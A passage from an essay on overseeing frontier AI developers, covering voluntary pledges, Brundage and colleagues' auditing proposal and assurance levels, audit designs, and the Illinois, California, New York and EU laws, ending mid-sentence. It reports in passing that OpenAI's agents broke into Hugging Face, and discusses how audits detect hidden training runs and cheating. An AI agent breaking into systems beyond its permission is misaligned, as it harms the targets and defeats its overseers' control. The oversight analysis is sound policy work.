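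Companies can also try different approaches while nobody knows which is best. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge and says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Suppose one developer judges biological risk from written questions and another from laboratory trials. After a few models, they may learn which method gave the better warning, which they could not do if a law had made both use written questions. But they have to publish enough for a comparison, and voluntary practice has not yet produced results that are easy to compare.

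Voluntary standards and agreements can also apply across borders. A US statute has little legal force over a developer in Seoul or Beijing, but the Seoul signatories included companies from South Korea, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. An ISO/IEC certificate can likewise mean the same thing to buyers in Japan and Canada. The Accord lacks this advantage because all six companies that signed it are American.

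People may also be more candid when an admission will not be used against them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI developers might tell a cooperative government agency about near-accidents that they would hide from a prosecutor. The comparison is limited, though, because the pilots' scheme works alongside compulsory licences and inspections, which give pilots something to gain from a waiver.

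Finally, voluntary rules let companies try out practices that may later become law. The White House wrote that the 2023 pledges were "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". The Accord likewise states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Legislators have already done this with some voluntary rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories had promised. A Texas law of the same year gives companies a possible defence if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI guidance. Legislators who copy an existing practice know that at least some companies can follow it, though they may also copy its omissions.

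Congress may take up the Accord's invitation sooner than its signatories expected. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form any federal effort will take and that states may move faster.

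### What buyers, insurers and investors can reward

A voluntary standard does not need a regulator to enforce it if customers or business partners insist on it. Corporate buyers of software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine a supplier's controls over security and related matters, although no general law requires one. Card companies went further by writing a security standard for businesses that handle card data and requiring compliance in their contracts. A shop that ignores the standard can face fees or lose the ability to take cards.

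Similar products for AI are beginning to appear. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate called AIUC-1, and includes technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. An insurer can use this evidence to set a price. In a hypothetical example, a company's cover costs $2 million a year without the certificate and $1.5 million with it. If the certificate costs $300,000, the company saves $200,000 by getting one. A small developer paying $100,000 for cover would lose money on the same certificate, because it costs more than the cover itself. Desai worries that expensive assessments could shut out smaller firms.

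Investors have similar leverage, since they can ask for an audit before they put money in, but it is less clear that they want to. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

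Markets are likely to handle risks to the buyer better than risks to other people. A hospital that buys an AI system has good reason to pay for proof that the system won't leak patient records. It has much less reason to pay extra for a system that is unlikely to help a stranger make a pathogen, because the hospital would bear only a tiny part of that harm. Liability insurance narrows this gap by covering harm to others for which the developer is legally responsible. But every policy has a limit, and a catastrophe could cost far more than an insurer would pay or a developer could afford. Frontier developers wrote their safety frameworks to address these catastrophic risks.

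### Can anyone enforce a promise?

The objection in principle to voluntary pledges is that no one has the job of monitoring them or the power to punish a breach. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, asked about enforcement before the White House had released the Accord. Competition makes the problem worse. If a month of extra testing would cost a developer $500 million in sales and a rival is about to release a similar model, the developer has the strongest financial reason to break its pledge just when the public most needs the pledge kept. Whether companies keep such pledges in practice is a separate question that requires evidence.

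Supporters can reply that a public promise can have legal force even if it appears in a non-binding document. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Broadly, it must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the claim mattered to their decisions. It does not have to show that any law required the claim. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

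Regulators have applied the same idea to AI. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. These cases concerned what companies told customers or investors about their products. There is no well-known case of a regulator or court penalising a frontier developer for breaking the 2023 or 2024 pledges, and the first deadlines under the Accord fall only at the end of December 2026. Legal enforcement of these pledges is therefore plausible but apparently untried.

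A prosecutor could use a promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December much more easily than a promise of "robust" internal controls, which could mean almost anything. If a signatory still had no auditor in February 2027 while its sales pages told customers that outsiders check its safeguards, the FTC or a state attorney general could point to a plainly false statement. But the company might have kept its promise just by hiring a friendly firm for a week.

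Securities law could matter more as developers sell shares to the public. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company already do, and Basu describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic. A company can be liable for materially false statements in a prospectus, so a claim there about independent audits would carry more legal risk than a voluntary commitment signed at a public ceremony. But courts often treat general statements about high standards as too vague for investors to rely on. Customers can do little under contract law unless the promise is in their own contract, though a large buyer could ask for it to be included.

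All of this depends on someone bringing a case. The president, who has praised self-policing, appoints the heads of both federal agencies. State attorneys general can act separately under their states' consumer-protection laws, and Democrats gained five attorney general offices in November, including Texas and Ohio.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. That is some evidence that pledges have legal weight. It also suggests that the easier a promise is to enforce, the more reason a company has to make it vague. A careful lawyer may well ask whether a client asked to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" could promise only to "aim to" do so. The signatories used that weaker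 wording for the meetings of their board committees.

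## The case for enforceable external audits

A developer still controls the check if it can word its own promise and nobody has to enforce it. Supporters of enforceable audits want to change that. Their most detailed text is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026. Brundage had spent seven years at OpenAI. He learned there that developers "kind of write their own rules", he told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

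Alongside the paper, Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that wants every frontier developer to undergo outside audits. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI does not plan to become a large audit firm, though Brundage mentions pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. Some of its supporters would gain from a bigger market for audits. One funder insures AI agents, and several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or other products. These interests are a good reason to check each step of the argument, which has four premises.

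### Why the developer's word is not enough

The argument begins with a conflict of interest, since the developer that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also wants to release it before its rivals do. Brundage and colleagues think this pressures safety staff to examine less, or approve sooner, than they should. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose that a week before a launch, nine tests have given reassuring results and one a worrying result. The team may search hard for a flaw in the worrying test and leave the other nine alone. An outsider who doesn't care about the launch date has less reason to scrutinize the worrying test more than the others.

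Close colleagues can also talk each other out of their doubts, even when no money is at stake. The paper cites government institutes in Britain and the United States, whose pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders need legal powers, because the developers had invited these testers.

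Brundage and colleagues accept that developers could publish more for the public to judge, but argue that the decisive evidence often has to stay confidential. Some of it is a trade secret, some would help criminals, and some concerns models that only the company's staff use. Even the material a company could safely publish may need an expert to interpret it.

Financial auditors also work with confidential information. They read contracts and bank records that a company's rivals would want to see, then publish an opinion on the company's accounts. A system card resembles those accounts, and the developer's safeguards resemble the internal controls that a financial auditor checks. The drawback of confidentiality is that the public must trust the auditor, so the argument works only if the auditor deserves more trust than the developer.

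The third premise is that other industries with serious risks already use outside assurance. Brundage's everyday example is a vacuum cleaner whose battery an independent laboratory has tested for fire risk. He also asked several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny different technologies receive. AI scored far below technologies that could kill fewer people in a single accident. He rightly told readers not to take the details too seriously, since the scores are AI systems' estimates. The comparison shows that companies can open their secrets to outsiders and stay in business, but not that outside checks always work. The paper discusses cases where they didn't, such as the failure of Enron's auditors.

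Brundage argues that audits make sense whether AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, or something much more dangerous. I think he is right about audits in general, but the two views lead to different conclusions about the law. Companies have long paid for electrical safety testing because customers and insurers wanted it, so someone who thinks AI is like electricity could be content to let buyers ask for audits. The case for requiring audits by law is much stronger if AI could cause harm on a scale that no buyer or insurer would cover.

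### Auditing the whole company

The fourth premise is that audits should cover the developer as an organisation, including models it has not released, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk.

An auditor can make this mistake by examining only the best-behaved product. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research tool has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. The product may also change after the audit, for instance when engineers loosen a filter or connect the model to new software. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that behaves well in short conversations works for hours as an agent. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its model weights badly. (The weights are the numbers that make up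 a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.)

Auditors would examine the developer's AI systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal computing use that a test of a model would miss. Suppose a developer's chips could provide 100 million hours of computing in three months, but its records show 60 million hours used for training and 30 million for serving customers. The other 10 million may be idle time or failed experiments, or they may have gone into a model the auditor doesn't know about.

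Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this shift from auditing models to auditing organisations, and weaknesses in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Auditing organisations would also cover a developer's internal use of its models, which Anthropic considers the more likely source of catastrophic misalignment. But a wider audit needs more access and produces conclusions that are harder to check. An auditor can set a pass mark for a test of biological knowledge much more easily than for a company's safety culture.

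### How much confidence an audit can give

A clean audit report may be based on two weeks of testing or two years of inspection. The four AI Assurance Levels are meant to show readers which kind of audit was done. At each higher level, the auditor accepts less without verifying it.

| Level and duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support | Recommendation and readiness, as of January 2026 |
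|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with and without its safety filters; some internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the system | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Baseline for all frontier AI; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some internal workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor repeated the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers; feasible by early to mid-2026 with investment |
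| AAL-3, high: several years | All models in full; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Early trials at the most advanced developers; perhaps feasible in early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Full access for several separate teams; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | Very little, mainly that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried hard to evade them | Research first, then trials; perhaps feasible in late 2027 |

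Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI" as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. As an illustration, they suggest that the most advanced developers might be those that, at some point in the past year, had released or built a system within three months of the best. They do not say who should eventually need AAL-3 or AAL-4, although they think a US–Chinese agreement on AI safety might require AAL-4. Their dates for the two highest levels are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon.

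Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which tests whether its model helps novices with biological weapons, ran the trial four times and reported only the best result. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the reported trial. An AAL-2 auditor who sampled the test logs might find one of the other three. An AAL-3 auditor could read all the logs. If the company had deleted the records of those three trials, an AAL-4 auditor should be able to detect the gap.

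Audits that provide more confidence cost more. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest developers, which may worry more about secrecy and delay.

Voluntary practice can still fall short of AAL-1, the lowest level. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, less than the few weeks that an AAL-1 audit typically takes. The White House Accord sets no minimum depth for its audits, so a signatory could keep its promise with an audit at AAL-1 or below.

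### The eight design principles

Assurance levels are one of eight principles that Brundage and colleagues set out for a mature system of audits:

1. Audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms that arise from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence.
2. Auditors judge the company as a whole.
3. Each audit has a stated assurance level.
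4. Auditors get deep access under secure conditions, for example by working on the company's premises or on its laptops.
5. Findings lapse when the facts behind them change. Auditors review governance once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use automatic monitoring for things that change daily.
6. Auditors are independent experts who disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between a developer and an audit firm.
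7. Auditors set their criteria in advance, choose their own methods, and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work.
8. Reports state clearly what the auditor examined, what the auditor concluded and why.

Some of these principles conflict. Fixed criteria make developers easier to compare, but an auditor who sticks to them may miss an unexpected danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry partway through. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft report and have its remaining objections recorded, but it could not rewrite the conclusions.

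The paper also argues that if a developer withholds evidence without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. A developer that refused to show its test logs, for example, would get a worse report. This penalizes refusal even without a law, but only for developers that have agreed to an audit.

### From a useful audit to a legal duty

*Frontier AI Auditing* mostly describes what a good audit would be and how to encourage developers to have one. A reader could accept all four premises and still think that audits should be voluntary. The case for a legal duty needs a further premise, that the least careful developers are the least likely to volunteer.

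Suppose three rivals are about to release similar models, and a thorough audit would delay each by two months. Two accept the delay. The third, which has the weakest safeguards, declines and wins customers while the others wait, and the public remains exposed to the model that most needed checking. The two published audits may make the industry look safer than it is, because they cover only the companies that agreed to be audited.

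Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part in audits, this could disadvantage responsible developers and leave the public exposed to the industry's "weakest links". They also doubt that pressure from customers will be enough. Some developers have little interest in selling to businesses, and one, Safe Superintelligence, may not release products for years, if at all.

However, the paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, but does not recommend a general mandate. It says a wider requirement would be a safeguard in case markets fail, but might burden innovators without making anyone much safer. At AVERI's launch, Brundage said the goal was universal audits, encouraged through insurance prices, investors' checks, and the purchasing rules of businesses and governments. According to the Associated Press, AVERI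 also supports requiring audits of every frontier developer.

A law requiring audits would also have to specify how deep they must go and who may carry them out. A careless developer might volunteer for a shallow audit that it expects to pass, so a law that required only "an audit" would do little about such developers. Legislators would also need a standard for the audits, since existing laws contain few substantive ones and mostly require developers to have their own safety policies.

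Timing is another difficulty. In late 2025 the specialist organisations had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. If a law demanded AAL-2 audits of every developer within months, some auditors would probably cut corners. Brundage has warned against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines. He suggests mixed teams of accountants, security testers, AI safety researchers and academics, who together might have a range of skills that few individuals have. A legislature could also require only the lowest level of audit at first and raise the requirement as the profession grows.

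### How positions moved in 2026

When AVERI launched in January, the United States had no federal law on AI safety, and President Trump had signed an order meant to discourage states from passing their own. Developers' opinions then changed quickly. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and mandatory incident reports. OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and promised to support state laws until then.

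OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including the two on independent evaluation that the governor signed that day. The company had lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning*. Other reporters, including Euronews in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), also treated the announcement as a reversal.

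OpenAI attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities, but it had other reasons too. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It may also have preferred one federal law to different state laws. None of this makes its new position wrong, but the position could change again if these pressures ease.

The shift brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic, which already supported tighter regulation. Both companies signed the White House Accord later that month. Signing the Accord was not necessarily a retreat from that position, since it allows for its promises to become law.

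Supporters of a legal duty still disagree about what it should include. "Independent assessment" could mean a short test by a friendly firm or years of inspection. OpenAI also asked for evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Depending on who controls them, these gates could give an outsider the power to block a release. Brundage thinks government approval before deployment will rarely, if ever, be the right approach for AI. Someone can support mandatory audits without wanting the auditor or the government to have a veto over every new model.

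### Four ways to organise it

Legislators could organise compulsory checks in several ways, which differ mainly in who has power over whom.

| Design | Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | Who can impose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors under public supervision | Left open by Brundage and colleagues, who warn against letting companies choose freely | Also left open; perhaps insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator | A supervisory body punishes bad auditors; the government punishes developers |
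| Competing licensed regulators | The developer chooses from regulators that the government has licensed | The developer | The private regulator, within its licence; the government can withdraw the licence |
| Compliance reviews against the developer's own framework | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer's management or board, unless a law makes a breach punishable |
| Government examiners | A public agency | Developers through compulsory fees, or taxpayers | The agency |

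Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A similar body for AI would accredit auditors, examine their work and fine or disqualify those who did it badly. The government would have the final say over its standards. Several governments might share the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could capture it. This design separates judging a developer from punishing it, but someone must first create the supervisory body, and Brundage and colleagues admit that passing the necessary laws may take time.

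Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who advises AVERI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Unlike auditors, these regulators would write detailed rules as well as check that their clients follow them, and they would compete to find better or cheaper methods. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of them, whereas developers could choose not to take part in the scheme Fathom has promoted.

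The government has to notice when a licensed regulator is too lenient, and that is hard if the harm is rare. Suppose the government sets the limit at a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and a lax regulator lets the risk rise to one in 1,000. There is still about a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, so the lax regulator would look as good as a strict one. The government could count smaller incidents and near-accidents instead, but it would need to know that these are a good guide to the risk of catastrophe.

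A compliance review is the easiest audit to introduce because the criteria already exist. The reviewer checks whether the developer did what its safety framework promised. Aidan Homewood, one of Brundage's co-authors, and colleagues examined such reviews in 2025. Anthropic's older framework promised a procedural review about once a year. A legal duty would stop a developer from cancelling the review or hiding a bad result. But, as with voluntary pledges, the developer would have a new reason to keep the framework's wording vague. Brundage and colleagues note that verification is worth little if a company claims only that it thought about safety before release, so they want auditors to use outside standards as well.

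Government examiners would have the clearest authority. In the United States, federal examiners work full-time at the largest banks. Their agencies appoint them, charge the banks fees, and can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. An examiner working at an AI developer could learn about a new model months before its release. Representative Gottheimer's bill would also put a public agency in charge by having the National Security Agency review powerful models, though this is closer to testing each model than to supervising developers permanently.

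Brundage and colleagues are wary of relying on governments. They think most agencies would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and they do not want one institution to have too much power over AI. How much agencies struggle to hire experts depends on the country. By their count, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while METR has about 21 to 50 employees of all kinds. The US government's equivalent is much smaller than the UK institute.

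These designs can also be combined. Government examiners could work inside the few most advanced developers and hire private specialists for particular tests, while private auditors check the rest. Even Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, partly because some of the evidence would be classified.

### Accountability and the burden on small firms

Some people may object that private auditors would exercise public power without public accountability. An audit firm's report might keep a product off the market, but the firm answers to its owners and clients, whereas voters can remove a government and courts can review an agency's decisions.

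Public supervision would help prevent private auditors from abusing their power, as would letting developers contest findings before an arbitrator. Another safeguard is to have the auditor report only the facts and a public authority decide the penalty. Private auditors might also protect against the abuse of public power, because a government would find it harder to use them for a politically motivated investigation. The legal problem has a US precedent. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed the accounting oversight board to continue, but ruled that its government supervisor must be able to remove its members more easily.

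This reply works well for auditors who check facts against a public standard. It works less well for Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, who would also write rules, so their licences would need stricter limits and a right of appeal. Protecting auditors from lawsuits creates another problem, because a lawsuit is one of the few ways an injured party can hold a private auditor to account. Brundage and colleagues still think some protection is necessary, since a small audit firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

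The other main objection is that mandates would entrench large firms. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House accuse AI companies of lobbying for rules that protect their dominance and raise their smaller rivals' costs. A $1 million audit is 0.1% of a $1 billion budget but 10% of a $10 million budget. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might give up on launching a product if they could not manage even a basic audit.

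OpenAI wants national rules to cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, so most start-ups would pay nothing. But it also wants the rules to depend on what a model can do, not on the size of the company. These aims would conflict if a small team found a cheap way to build a very capable model. I think the team should still have an audit, because its model could do as much damage as a large company's. A levy on the whole industry could pay for it.

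Audits might also help some small developers. A hospital may choose a famous company over an unknown start-up because the name is reassuring, and a respected audit would give the start-up evidence to show the hospital. This works only if the audit is affordable and buyers trust it.

OpenAI also said that national safety rules should not be used to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. This would protect many small developers and researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about weakest links, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. *Frontier AI Auditing* deals mainly with closed models and leaves most of this problem unsolved. An auditor could examine an open model before its release, but the monitoring that AAL-3 relies on would be of little use once the model was running on other people's computers.

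## What the laws require and what breaking them costs

Most laws on frontier AI do not require an audit. Illinois passed the first state law that does, and its audits begin in 2028. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models and lets its own officials test them too, but it leaves outside evaluation to a voluntary code. Two newer California laws deal with auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

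| Law | Type | Whom it covers | Who checks what | Criterion | Who sees the result | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory audit | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An independent third party audits the developer every year | The law's framework requirements, including that the developer follows its own framework | The state emergency agency and Attorney General; the public, with redactions | Audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
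| California SB 53 | Published framework | Mainly frontier developers above the same revenue | The developer assesses its own risks | The developer's framework | The public; the state emergency office gets summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework | Mainly frontier developers above the same revenue | The developer assesses its own risks | The developer's framework | The public; a new state office gets incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
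| EU AI Act | Compulsory testing by the developer, with government powers to test | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The developer evaluates the model; the European Commission may also do so | The Act's duties and state-of-the-art test methods | The Commission's AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
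| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary scheme | Providers that sign | The developer and, with exemptions, external evaluators | The Code's measures and the developer's framework | The AI Office | Published July 2025 | None of its own |
| California SB 813 | Standards for auditors | Verification organisations | State working groups draw up standards | Not yet written | Not applicable | Signed September 2026 | None for developers |
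| California AB 1405 | Register | Anyone who offers AI audits | Auditors register with the state | Registration rules | Not applicable | Signed September 2026 | Unregistered auditors may not do audits |

### The audit in Illinois

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the bill database LegiScan (*IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law was not a response to that attack. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

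The law's duties to file disclosure statements with the state and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that first qualifies after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Since the threshold depends on the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that first passed $500 million in 2028 would have until about the start of April 2029.

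Two law firms describe the audit's scope slightly differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, refers to compliance with the Illinois law as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers only to the law's framework requirements. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer filed its incident reports on time, because that is a separate duty.

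On either reading, the auditor works largely from a document that the developer wrote. Under the text that passed through the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that addresses certain subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer can't leave out internal use, but it can still write lenient or vague rules, which would leave the auditor little to check.

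The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive the results. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*), so a member of the public who thinks an audit was a sham cannot sue under it.

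### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to assess them. The statute defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous capabilities or behaviour. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to involve any.

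A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The signed law mainly enforces honesty and consistency. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

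For example, a company might promise in its framework to do two weeks of red-teaming before every major release. If it stops after three days, it has broken a promise that SB 53 makes enforceable. However, the Attorney General first has to find out, and without an audit may depend on a whistleblower or an accidental disclosure in the system card. SB 53 protects whistleblowers partly for this reason.

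New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. DLA Piper considers the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit.

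Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate across the country. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the Illinois law part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because a developer could probably use the same framework in all three states but would still need an auditor for Illinois and have to track different deadlines.

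### Rules for auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 may make audits better without making them compulsory. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits if a state-approved body had certified them. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law as enacted asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits.

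A register makes it possible to exclude bad auditors, but an auditor's presence on it doesn't show that any particular audit was thorough. It could also create problems for organisations such as METR that test models without calling themselves auditors. Whether they have to register will depend on how the state applies the definition of an audit.

Virginia's legislature asked a commission to study a licensing system for verification organisations and recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027. Illinois requires audits but has no comparable licensing system. Auditors on California's register could do the Illinois work, although the Illinois law does not appear to require California registration. California does not itself require audits of frontier developers.

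### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

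The Act does not itself require an outside evaluator. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise that in many cases qualified independent evaluators will test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests.

A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The second is when it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

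Both exemptions could become broad. The first could carry forward a mistake about the older model, as with Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The second makes sense while testing organisations are scarce, but a developer could also get no applicants because it offered testers only three days of access and strictly limited what they could publish. The AI Office would need to see the terms of the offer to know whether the developer had seriously tried to find testers.

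OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does so.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a provider for documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider has to give access, which may include source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading information.

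The European Commission's powers under the AI Act go further than the Illinois audit in one respect, because a public authority can choose and run the tests. But the Commission decides when to use these powers, so a developer might go years without an evaluation. Unlike the EU's rules for very large online platforms, or New York City's law on hiring software, the AI Act does not require frontier developers to commission regular independent audits.

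The American and European laws also leave different gaps. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could build a powerful model before selling anything and so stay below the $500 million revenue threshold in all three states. The EU has no revenue threshold, but its rules generally apply only when a provider places a model on the European market. A company with little revenue that used a dangerous model only for its own research might therefore avoid the main duties under both sets of laws.

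### Congress and the state laws

No federal law requires audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act and Representative Gottheimer's proposal for reviews by the National Security Agency are still bills. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it does not legally require audits either.

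Congress could also remove the state duties by pre-emption, which means using federal law to replace or block state law. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The proposal failed that July, as the California Attorney General's Office noted in *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. A later attempt to attach a ban to the annual defence bill also failed.

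The Trump administration then looked for other ways to limit state laws. The president's December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department group to challenge them in court, and the Federal Communications Commission asked whether its existing powers allowed it to override them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta joined 23 others in opposing the inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order alone, but a court can block a statute that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

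The delay in Illinois gives Congress a year to act before the first compulsory audit. If Congress requires audits nationally, developers may need only one audit for the whole country. If it passes a weaker disclosure law that overrides state laws, the Illinois requirement could end before anyone has carried out an audit.

### When compliance pays

A simple formula from the economics of crime shows how penalties and audits work together. Suppose a firm cares only about money. It will comply when

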